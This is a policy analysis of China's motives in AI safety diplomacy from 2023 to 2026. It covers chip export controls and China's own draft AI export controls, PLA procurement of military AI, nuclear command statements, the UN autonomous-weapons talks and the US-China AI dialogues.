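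Beijing relaxed the block that summer. Analysts told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, that the government wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal. *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that each company had received 10,000 H200s by August. Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Most of the rest had to stay outside the mainland. Much of it was confined to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

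The limits on imports protect Chinese chipmakers. Huawei needs large customers to fund better designs, and it would lose some of them if companies like ByteDance could buy as many H200s as they liked. The government therefore lets in enough foreign chips for China's best developers to keep training models, and steers other demand towards domestic chips. It also favours domestic chips through procurement discounts and cheap electricity. James reports that they already dominate the Chinese market.

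A government pursuing self-reliance can still want relief from export controls, but it will want some kinds more than others. Chipmaking tools would speed up self-reliance, while large sales of finished chips could undermine it. Access to foreign chip factories would help Chinese designers directly, and renting computing power abroad would let companies train models without bringing Nvidia hardware into the country. Beijing's refusal of H200s is good evidence that it would not concede much to get more of them. The refusal is little guide to what Beijing would concede for advanced lithography machines, which Washington has not offered.

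### Cooperation without relief

The events of autumn 2026 are the best available test of whether Beijing makes its cooperation on safety depend on chips. In September it accepted the incident channel after talks that left out export controls. On 16 November Washington announced the new chip rule. China's foreign and commerce ministries condemned it the next day, and the commerce ministry said the rule departed from an "important consensus" between the two leaders. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports the commerce ministry's threat of countermeasures.

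Neither ministry threatened the AI dialogue, although Beijing has suspended security talks over unrelated grievances before. In July 2024, it broke off nuclear arms-control talks with Washington over American weapons sales to Taiwan. This time, Xi met Trump as planned, two days after the protests. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), and Bessent said the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI.

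Beijing may still hope to be rewarded later. Alicia García Herrero, the Natixis economist, told China Money Network that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump is Xi's best hope of doing so, because Beijing believes officials below Trump are behind the latest measures. On this view, AI talks help by keeping relations with Trump friendly, without anyone having to propose a trade. Xi would have further chances to raise the matter at the G20 summit in Miami in December and before the trade truce expires, on 10 January 2027 according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

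If Beijing was using the talks to delay new controls, it had little success in 2026. The Commerce Department moved to close what it called loopholes in the chip rules around the start of June, a few weeks after Xi and Trump agreed to start an AI dialogue, and acted again in November. The department might have acted sooner or gone further without the talks, but nobody can show that. García Herrero's explanation also applies to everything else the two countries cooperate on, including drug controls and farm trade, so it does not explain why Beijing would choose AI safety.

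### "Overstretching" national security

Chinese officials' standard objection to the US controls is that Washington "overstretches the concept of national security", meaning that it treats ordinary trade as a threat in order to hold back Chinese industry. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun used the phrase about the November rule, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry's Chinese-language statement that day uses the verb *fanhua*, "to generalise", which Global Times translates literally.

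China's objection to export controls often appears in texts about AI safety. Xi included it in the passage on risk in his July speech, and TC260 lists the controls among the dangers in its 2026 framework. This gives some support to the idea that China uses safety talks to win access to chips, since a government that describes chip controls as a safety problem can ask for their removal in any safety negotiation. But TC260 was writing mainly for Chinese companies, which could not lift the controls, so its passage works better as a warning to find other suppliers.

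Guo also accused Washington of interfering in trade between China and other countries. Beijing is worried about more than chips, because the US-led Pax Silica group could leave China outside the supply chains that most advanced economies share. The November rule adds to this pressure. Of the five countries it names, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are founding members of WAICO, and Singapore belongs to Pax Silica. The rule exempts qualifying American buyers, so US cloud companies can keep building data centres in all five countries more easily than local or Chinese firms can.

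Safety talks offer Beijing some protection against exclusion. Governments deciding whose technology to buy may find it harder to treat China as an outsider if Washington itself consults China about AI dangers. China could gain this benefit even if Washington sold it no more chips, which could explain why Beijing kept talking after the November rule. This motive is similar to seeking international influence, and little in the public record distinguishes the two.

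### China's own export controls

In October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own. On the 16th, the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export-control catalogue. They invited comments on the draft but required exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies immediately.

Officials had been discussing such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and other companies since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, and the draft falls between these. The table combines details from the commerce ministry's answers to reporters, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), and Chan Ho-him's Associated Press article, *China moves to curb tech exports, including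 AI, citing national security risks* (2026).

| Treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Export ban | AI that writes and mutates malicious code; core technology of models trained on sensitive national data; agents for defence and critical infrastructure |
| Export licence | Models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities; AI that helps find software flaws; some chip designs |
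| Automatic licence | Publishing technology as open source; Chinese companies' own data centres abroad; having Chinese chips made abroad; joint research using foreign resources |
| No licence | Foreign use through a website, app or programming interface; small versions that run on a user's device; technology already in the public domain |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max each have more than 2 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A foreign bank could still use either model through an online service without the Chinese developer needing a licence. The controls would apply if the developer installed a restricted model on the bank's own servers.

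The commerce ministry's first stated reason is safety. It says that terrorists or other hostile groups could use the banned hacking tools against critical infrastructure, and that the controls will help keep AI under human control. This reasoning is convincing for malicious code but much less so for large models in general, because developers would automatically get a licence to publish even the restricted models as open source, and anyone could then download them. An export licence also would not stop a model from escaping its developer's control inside China.

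The exemptions are better evidence of what Beijing values. It now sees its best models as worth protecting, a change from 2022, when Chinese commentators were asking why the country had no ChatGPT. But it also wants foreigners to use them, and its controls have not hindered that much. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registration for open release and overseas licensing within a week of the announcement. The commerce ministry promised WAICO members extra help in obtaining controlled technology, which gives countries a practical reason to join.

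Two other exemptions made it easy to send chip designs to factories abroad and to run Chinese models in overseas data centres. The ministries' decision to grant them shows how much Chinese companies still depend on foreign hardware. The American rule of November restricts both activities, so Beijing had good reason to want it withdrawn.

The draft also weakens China's complaint about overstretching, because Beijing is now restricting technology on national security grounds too. It has extended the argument to solar panels because spacecraft and military equipment use them. The commerce ministry describes its controls as precise and in line with international practice, and American officials describe theirs in similar terms.

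Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* repeats the official position that the revision is routine and not aimed at any country. Whatever the intention, export controls give Beijing something to trade, and it has used them that way before. In October 2025, ten days after Washington extended its blacklists to subsidiaries, China's commerce ministry responded with new measures. Within weeks, both governments agreed to suspend their new restrictions for a year. China also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until late November 2026.

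This record is the strongest reason to doubt that Beijing relies on safety talks to win access to chips. Beijing has already obtained relief by threatening supplies that American factories need, and a promise to test models more carefully would be a weak substitute. Chinese diplomats will probably go on raising chip controls whenever AI is on the agenda, as they did in Geneva. An offer of joint testing or inspections in return for letting foreign data centres keep serving Chinese companies after the February deadline would be clearer evidence of a trade, but none had become public by early December.

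## Military AI: building it while discussing limits on it

American officials justify chip controls largely as a way to slow the Chinese military's use of AI. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are buying AI for drones, surveillance and command, while Chinese diplomats call for human control over weapons. These policies are compatible if Beijing wants to avoid an accidental war without giving up useful weapons. In that case, it would likely welcome crisis hotlines and promises about nuclear launches but resist rules restricting weapons it plans to use.

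### From civilian research to "intelligentised" warfare

The State Council planned for military AI from the start, making "military-civilian integration" one of the 2017 plan's main tasks. The plan, translated in DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), called for regular contact between universities, companies and arms manufacturers, common technical standards, and shared research facilities. The State Council wanted AI of all kinds to become "quickly embedded in the field of national defense innovation" and military technology to find civilian uses.

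Chinese strategists use the term "intelligentised warfare" for warfare in which AI shapes weapons, command and decisions. They see it as the successor to "informatised" warfare, which depends on networks and precise data. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". By 2026 it had become a planning priority. Nishanth P's article for the defence publisher Janes, *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*, reports that the 15th Five-Year Plan emphasises AI, unmanned and autonomous systems, and the information networks that connect them.

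Purchases are better evidence of what the Chinese military wants from AI than plans are, because they involve spending money. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) examined 343 AI contracts that Chinese military units and state-owned arms companies had awarded in 2020. The buyers wanted autonomous vehicles, analysis of surveillance data, automatic target recognition, electronic warfare tools and software that predicts when equipment will fail. CSET estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), collected 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024 and found many universities and younger private companies among the suppliers, which is roughly what the State Council had asked for in 2017.

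The PLA also uses China's commercial language models. In October 2025 Reuters identified a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. It also found a November 2024 tender for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had unveiled a vehicle that runs on DeepSeek's software and can carry out support missions on its own at 50 kilometres an hour.

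Tenders show what officers want, which may differ from what they receive. Reuters could not establish whether the robot dogs had been delivered, and a vehicle at an arms maker's launch event may be far from ready for combat. Still, this procurement makes it very unlikely that Beijing talks about limits because it has decided against military AI. It also shows why a limit would be hard to verify. An army can run the same downloaded model for logistics one day and for choosing targets the next, and inspectors can't count those uses the way they count missile silos.

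### How a malfunction could become a crisis

Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* warns that a malfunctioning AI application could make an unintended war more likely. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, is worried that one country could mistake such a malfunction for a deliberate attack, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. An imaginary incident near Taiwan shows how this could happen:

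1. A Chinese surveillance drone loses contact with its operators. Its navigation software misreads a sensor and turns the drone towards an American destroyer.
2. Software on the destroyer compares the drone's path with known attack patterns and classifies it as a threat. The captain has about a minute to decide, and shoots it down.
3. Chinese officers know only that an American ship has destroyed a drone on a routine patrol. Their own software combines the loss with the movements of American aircraft nearby and estimates that an attack has probably begun.
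4. Chinese commanders move mobile missile launchers out of their bases to protect them. Some of China's missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, so American analysts cannot tell which kind they are watching.
5. Washington raises the alert level of its nuclear forces. Officers in Beijing take this as confirmation that the first warning was right.

People make every important decision in this sequence, but they decide badly because software gives them wrong information and too little time to check it. A rule that only a person may launch a nuclear weapon would help at the end, but it would not prevent the first five steps.

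A sceptical person can sometimes stop such a sequence. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. He might have found it harder to doubt an AI system that combined many sources into one confident assessment.

The imaginary crisis would be easiest to interrupt between the second and third steps, when a phone call could establish that the drone had malfunctioned. China has a poor record of taking such calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing declined. In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Global Times'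 *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The governments listed the memorandum separately from the AI incident channel and left open whether the channel covers military systems. If it does not, a malfunctioning drone would fall under the memorandum, and a civilian AI agent attacking a power grid would fall under the channel. Officials might lose time working out which one applied.

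Beijing has a selfish reason to want such arrangements to work, since an accidental war would badly hurt China no matter whose software failed first. That makes the stability motive plausible. But agreeing to a hotline is weak evidence of that motive, because the PLA would not have to give up any drones. Answering the hotline during a crisis would be stronger evidence.

### What Xi and Biden agreed about nuclear weapons

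In Lima on 16 November 2024, Xi and Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House account. They also said that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The idea of human control had come from the American side. That May, a State Department official, Paul Dean, had publicly urged China and Russia to match a commitment the United States, Britain and France had already made.

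The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves out early warning, where AI might interpret satellite and radar data, and decision support, where AI might estimate an enemy's intentions or recommend a response. The leaders also provided no way to check compliance, and they did not define "human control", so an official who had thirty seconds to approve a computer's recommendation might satisfy the wording.

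The omission of early warning matters more as China's nuclear posture changes. The Pentagon says in its annual reports on the Chinese military that the PLA is moving towards "early warning counterstrike", in which China would launch its missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads landed. The Pentagon has an interest in stressing the Chinese threat, but if it is right, Chinese leaders would have to decide within minutes whether to launch, based on whatever information their sensors and software provided.

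American policy had already gone further than the joint Lima statement with China. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" includes warning and analysis, which the Lima statement does not mention.

The promise probably required Beijing to give up very little. No Chinese leader is likely to want software to decide on nuclear war, especially since the Party insists on commanding the armed forces itself. China was also still refusing to resume the nuclear arms-control talks it had broken off that July, thereby avoiding discussions that might have led to questions about its arsenal. Its conduct is equally consistent with wanting stability and with wanting to end Biden's last meeting with Xi on a good note.

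Chinese experts have suggested ways to make the promise more useful. AI Safety in China reports that Sun Chenghao, Xiao's colleague at Tsinghua, would bring in the other nuclear powers, including Russia, Britain and France, and take the principle to the UN. He also wants Washington and Beijing to work out operational details, such as red lines that both could accept and frameworks for assessing risks. But he considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. Xiao suggests holding joint or parallel exercises and agreeing on what the main terms mean.

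Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also wants red lines for AI in nuclear command, but she says China would not join risk-assessment or compliance frameworks that the United States alone had designed. That condition would complicate any inspection. None of these scholars speaks for the government, but their proposals show that people in China's policy community have noticed the gaps in the Lima statement and are free to discuss them in public.

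The government has been slower to follow up. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, it called for human control of weapons, quality checks on military AI and ways to respond when something goes wrong, and promised to avoid an AI arms race. Concordia AI points out that the paper's section on nuclear weapons did not mention risks from AI, although Xi had discussed that risk with Biden a year before. Concordia suggests the drafters may have concentrated on AI and chemical weapons instead because China had just co-hosted a workshop on that subject.

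Xi's meeting with Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026 appeared to widen the promise from nuclear weapons to military operations in general. AsiaOne reports that, according to Bessent, both leaders agreed no major operation should start without a human being involved. China's published account is vaguer and does not mention military operations. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Beijing may have agreed to what Bessent described and chosen not to publicise it, or Bessent may have given a general remark a more specific meaning. Until China confirms his version, it is safer to treat the military promise as an American claim.

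Even Bessent's version would leave both armed forces a lot of discretion, because he did not say what counts as "major" and a person can be "involved" without being in control.

### A narrow definition at the United Nations

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In April 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but stressed that the ban should not cover developing or producing them. Elsa Kania, one of the translators of the 2017 plan, noted that on the same day China's air force released details of a competition for autonomous drone swarms.

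China explained what it meant by such weapons in a paper for the 2018 talks. It listed five basic characteristics:

- The weapon carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and develops abilities beyond what people expected.

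A weapon with all five characteristics would be useless to most armies, because its own side could not aim it or call it off. International law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a ban would add little. A drone that chose its own targets but obeyed an order to return would fall outside the definition, as would a swarm that could not be recalled but attacked only warships. China made the distinction explicit in a second paper, in 2022, which called weapons with the five characteristics "unacceptable" and treated other autonomous weapons as acceptable if people could suspend them at any time and they complied with the laws of war.

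The Pentagon's definition is much wider. Its directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The two definitions serve different purposes, since the Pentagon uses its own to decide which weapons need a special review and has never proposed banning them all. Still, the difference shows how a government could support a ban in Geneva and keep building most of the weapons campaigners want to prohibit.

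China has also been reluctant to let the discussion move to a larger forum. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. The United States voted in favour and China abstained.

The Geneva talks reached a decisive point at a CCW conference in November 2026. Fifty countries had called for a strict mandate to negotiate binding rules, while Russia, the United States and Israel were among those resisting a timetable, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. China's position was closer to the majority's. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), also based on the Guardian, lists China among the countries that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol, but does not specify which of the two China expressed.

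All 128 parties to the convention had to agree, so a single country could block the result. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened over the last two days. A binding protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", and then just an instrument. At about half past three on the final morning, "elaborate" replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions disappeared. Løvold blames Russia and the United States and does not describe China as an obstacle. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that governments now have until 2028 to draw up a possible accord, with no commitment to make it binding.

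China accepted that decision, like everyone else. Its willingness to go further is some evidence that it would accept certain kinds of binding rules, but weak evidence that it would accept strict ones. Because Russia objected from the first day, China could support a protocol with little risk of having to sign one soon. A protocol based on China's own narrow definition would also barely affect the PLA's purchases. The new process gives China a veto over the definition, so its negotiators can defend the narrow one for as long as they like.

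### The summits on responsible military AI

Outside the UN, a group of governments has held three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each produced a voluntary text, and China endorsed only the first.

| Summit | Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
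| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Hague text was modest, and officials described the Seoul one as more "action-oriented", according to *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. The Seoul blueprint also included a passage on nuclear weapons, which Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) highlighted. That headline overstates the agreement, because the blueprint was not binding and could not ban anything.

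Nine weeks after China declined to endorse the Seoul text, Xi agreed with Biden in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China cannot have objected to that basic idea. The wording may explain the difference. Governments in Seoul called for human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, much as the United States had in 2022, while Xi endorsed control over the decision alone. A government that wanted to use AI in early warning and analysis, but keep the launch order in human hands, would reject the Seoul wording and accept the Lima wording.

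This is an inference, because the blueprint covered many other subjects and Beijing never said what it disliked. Fox News reported that when Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning was asked about it the next day, she said China had sent a delegation to explain its principles and referred to Xi's 2023 initiative on AI governance. China may also have preferred to make a promise directly to an American president rather than join a list of sixty countries.

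A general dislike of forums run by American allies is a less convincing explanation, because China endorsed the text agreed in 2023 in the Netherlands, which is also an American ally. Relations may have worsened after that, but the texts also became more demanding.

A Coruña is weaker evidence about China, because the United States also declined to sign. Officials from 85 countries discussed a 20-point declaration on human oversight, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). Much of it resembles what Beijing had recommended in its white paper ten weeks earlier. China could refuse without standing out, and only 40 countries initially backed the declaration, compared with more than 60 in Seoul, RSIS (2026) reports. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026)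 attributes some of the hesitation to tension between Washington and its European allies.

Some of China's partners did endorse the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Foreign Ministry, 2026). It lists 45 endorsers, including Pakistan, Kenya, Senegal and Georgia, all four of which joined WAICO later that year. Pakistan buys most of its imported weapons from China, so its endorsement suggests that Beijing either did not ask its partners to withhold their endorsement or could not persuade them.

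### Which limits Beijing accepts

China has repeatedly accepted limits on things it has little interest in doing, such as letting software order a nuclear strike or building a weapon that nobody can stop. It has held back from supporting texts, even voluntary ones, that cover more of how armed forces prepare and make decisions. This is close to what we would expect from a government that fears accidents but wants to keep its military options.

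A wish to look responsible explains the pattern less well. Endorsing the Seoul blueprint would have brought China good publicity and no legal duties, while refusing it led to a day of critical headlines. Military secrecy is a stronger rival explanation. Armed forces dislike questions about their command systems and tests, whatever they think of AI, so a secretive government with no particular fear of accidents might have made the same choices about which documents to sign.

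The United States has been no more willing than China to accept limits, although it has been more open about its own rules. The Pentagon has a published policy requiring senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The PLA is not known to have published an equivalent. In 2023 the United States also launched a declaration on responsible military AI, which more than fifty countries had joined by the end of 2024, without China. Under Trump, however, the United States has stayed out of the A Coruña text and opposed binding rules in Geneva, preferring to leave controls to each country.

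The United States has also used military AI in war, so its promises about human involvement are already being tested in practice. Bot Mutiny cites reports that the American military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour, which would give one officer approving all of them less than four seconds for each. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders can judge its promises only by what the PLA buys and what Beijing declines to sign.

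## Talks with the United States from 2023 to 2026: the motives under test

The United States leads in the frontier AI that worries Chinese officials, and it imposes most of the technology controls they want lifted. Beijing therefore has the most to gain or lose in talks with Washington, whatever it wants from AI safety diplomacy. Beijing was slow to agree to talks in 2023, took part once in 2024, and then held no more for two years. Between May and September 2026, it agreed to a regular dialogue and an incident channel.

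### Beijing's "cold shoulder"

Washington made the first approach. Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on President Biden's National Security Council, describes it in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation published as the May 2026 summit began. He says the White House wanted AI safety on the agenda when Biden met Xi, and Beijing's initial response was "essentially a cold shoulder". Chinese officials were unhappy about export controls and felt the Americans were asking for safety talks while competition over AI was heating up.

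China eventually agreed to hold formal talks on AI with the United States when Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023. Gewirtz thinks Chinese officials had noticed that other countries expected the two strongest AI powers to show leadership, and saw little downside in taking part. He does not claim to know whether his side "wore them down or won them over".

International standing explains this decision best. A government alarmed about AI would hardly have needed so much persuading to discuss it. Beijing was reluctant to talk to Washington in particular, though it was willing to talk about AI risk elsewhere that autumn. Xi launched his own governance initiative in October, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks later.

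Chip controls help explain why Beijing was reluctant, but not why it eventually agreed. If Beijing had planned to trade its cooperation for concessions, an American request for talks was an obvious time to ask for them, and Gewirtz does not mention any such demand. His account comes from one side only, and he has some reason to present the outcome as a success for American persistence. But the motive he gives for Beijing's eventual agreement is hardly flattering.

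### Geneva, May 2024

The two governments held only one round of those talks, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. McGuire's contrast between American technical experts and Chinese diplomats who complained about chips may be too simple.

Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists the science ministry, the planning commission, the Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry as supporting agencies on the Chinese side. So although the Foreign Ministry led, officials who understood the technology, or at least their colleagues, also took part. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, so diplomats had a large role there too.

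According to Geopolitechs, the two governments differed mainly in what they wanted from the meeting. Washington treated it as a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing seemed to treat it more like the two countries' past climate talks, which were partly technical but also served as a "cooperation pillar" that helped steady the whole relationship.

Beijing refused at least one American request in Geneva. A month later, White House official Tarun Chhabra said that China had not accepted limits on the use of AI in its nuclear forces, according to The Washington Times (2024). He still defended the talks and hoped they would continue. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory, calls the talks' outcomes "modest".

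Six months after that refusal, Xi agreed with Biden in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China credits the Geneva dialogue with producing the Lima statement, and that may be right. But the officials in Geneva may have lacked the authority to promise anything about nuclear forces, Beijing may have been saving the promise for a meeting between leaders, or the Americans may have asked for more in Geneva than Xi later gave. Any of these would make the refusal poor evidence that China was indifferent to nuclear accidents.

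China's wish for calmer relations with Washington explains the Geneva meeting better than any of the four motives proposed for its diplomacy. If Beijing had mainly feared AI, it would probably have put its technical agencies in the lead. It complained about US chip restrictions but made no known offer in return for easing them. A single meeting let Beijing show that the two governments could still work together on something, while committing it to little.

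### Two years without a meeting

No second round followed in Biden's remaining eight months in office, and the Trump administration then lost interest altogether. Gewirtz recalls that Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked AI safety, which made talks with China a "non-starter". Most of the pause therefore reflects American priorities, and we can infer very little from it about China's.

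Some well-connected Chinese experts wanted to resume the talks before Washington did. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the two governments to revive their official dialogue on AI. In February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference. Neither spoke for the government, and calling for talks did not commit Beijing to anything while Washington did not want them. But both made their appeals before the event that changed American minds, so Chinese interest was not just a reaction to it.

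Sheehan asked people involved in TC260's September 2025 framework what its new passages on misuse and loss of control meant for policy. They said that the subject was on the agenda but that government officials had not yet decided what they thought about it.

### What Mythos changed

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Gewirtz says the Trump administration began to take AI safety more seriously within about a month of Anthropic's first briefings on the model. Officials could dismiss earlier warnings as conjecture about the distant future, but this model could already expose American networks to attack.

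The risk also made China's position matter more. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, pointed out that if Chinese developers were nine months behind, one of them would have a model like Mythos in nine months. Criminals anywhere might then use it for ransomware attacks on water treatment plants, whatever the two governments intended.

Relations were otherwise poor that spring. In the same month, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused organisations "principally based in China" of copying American frontier models on an industrial scale, according to Global News' *White House accuses China of theft of AI technology ahead of summit* (2026). The alleged method was distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. About three weeks later, Trump agreed in Beijing to talk about AI.

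Accounts differ on whether Mythos alarmed Chinese leaders too. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that shared alarm led officials from both countries to quietly explore an emergency channel before the summit. Some of Sheehan's contacts thought Chinese officials regarded Mythos as one more cybersecurity problem of a kind they had handled for years, while others thought the officials "seem pretty shook". Sheehan himself guessed that the Americans were pushing the topic, but said this was not based on inside information.

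Sheehan and Gewirtz also disagreed about whether Chinese officials share American officials' deep concern about foreign terrorists with biological weapons or hacking tools. Sheehan suggested, in what he called a "half-baked take", that Chinese officials worry much less about such groups because they see the United States as the main threat. Gewirtz thought that no government plans for the worst as obsessively as the Communist Party under Xi. In his view, Chinese officials had been calm about AI-assisted weapons only because they doubted that AI added much to what attackers could already do. If he is right, a model that clearly gave attackers more help would quickly change their minds.

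The difference matters because the Americans defined the new talks around this danger. After the summit of 13–15 May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", which include terrorists and criminal gangs. He ranked planned discussion of "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements. China's Foreign Ministry announced a "constructive exchange" on AI and an intergovernmental dialogue, but gave no details of what the dialogue would cover. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off.

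Chips also drew attention at the same summit. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was not on the White House's first list of business leaders for the trip, but boarded Trump's plane when it stopped in Alaska to refuel. Fudan University researchers write that people in China were watching closely for signals about export controls.

Washington's change of mind is enough to explain why the two governments agreed in May 2026 to set up a new dialogue. Beijing had attended such a dialogue before and had little reason to refuse another, whatever it thought of Mythos. After two years of domestic work on frontier risks, it was probably more concerned about risk than in 2023, but the timing of the agreement is not good evidence of that.

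### What Chinese experts asked for

Chinese specialists published their views on the talks in the days around the summit. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set out the clearest conditions:

- **Reciprocity.** Both countries would share information on incidents, methods of testing models, and ways to detect deepfakes. China would not submit to rules that the United States had written alone.
- **A narrow scope.** The talks should concentrate on high risks, such as cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control and threats to critical infrastructure.
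- **No closed club.** A few technological powers should not settle global rules without the Global South.

Cai coupled the second condition with a warning against using AI security to justify restrictions on civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers. Washington had already restricted most of these or was considering doing so. She seems to have had in mind measures like the US rule of November 2026 on renting chips in overseas data centres.

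Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University also favoured modest aims. She called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and preferred subjects where both countries clearly face the same risk. Her colleague Sun Chenghao listed more subjects, from terrorist misuse and runaway agents to AI's effects on employment and its use in public health.

Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, argued that only China and the United States had the resources and convening power to lead the world towards effective rules. This is hard to reconcile with Cai's rejection of a club of powers, unless the two countries lead and everyone else gets a real vote. It also suits Beijing to make the first argument to Washington and the second to the members of WAICO.

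China would give up little under these conditions. None of them would require Beijing to open a laboratory to inspectors or slow a developer down, and Beijing could cite the demand for reciprocity to refuse anything that would. The conditions are still reasonable, and an American official could accept most of them without embarrassment. Xiao and Cai had also both asked for ways to communicate about AI incidents four months before Bessent proposed an alert system, and the idea was already respectable in Beijing when he did.

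### New York, 20 September 2026

After the May summit, Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen weeks to start. On Sunday 20 September, he and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan. Stanciuc reports that the bank lent the rooms because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close much of the area. Working-level officials continued the talks into Monday.

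Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He described this as a communication channel, nothing like a treaty. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei had reported that the Americans also planned to bring up cyberattacks carried out by AI and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

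Greer said that export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the discussion. Nobody has said whether the Chinese side tried to include them. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. China's official summary contained no response to the American proposal.

Four days later, the commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultations, then in their eighth round (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). The 2026 talks were therefore part of a different series from the Geneva talks, which diplomats and security officials had led for both countries.

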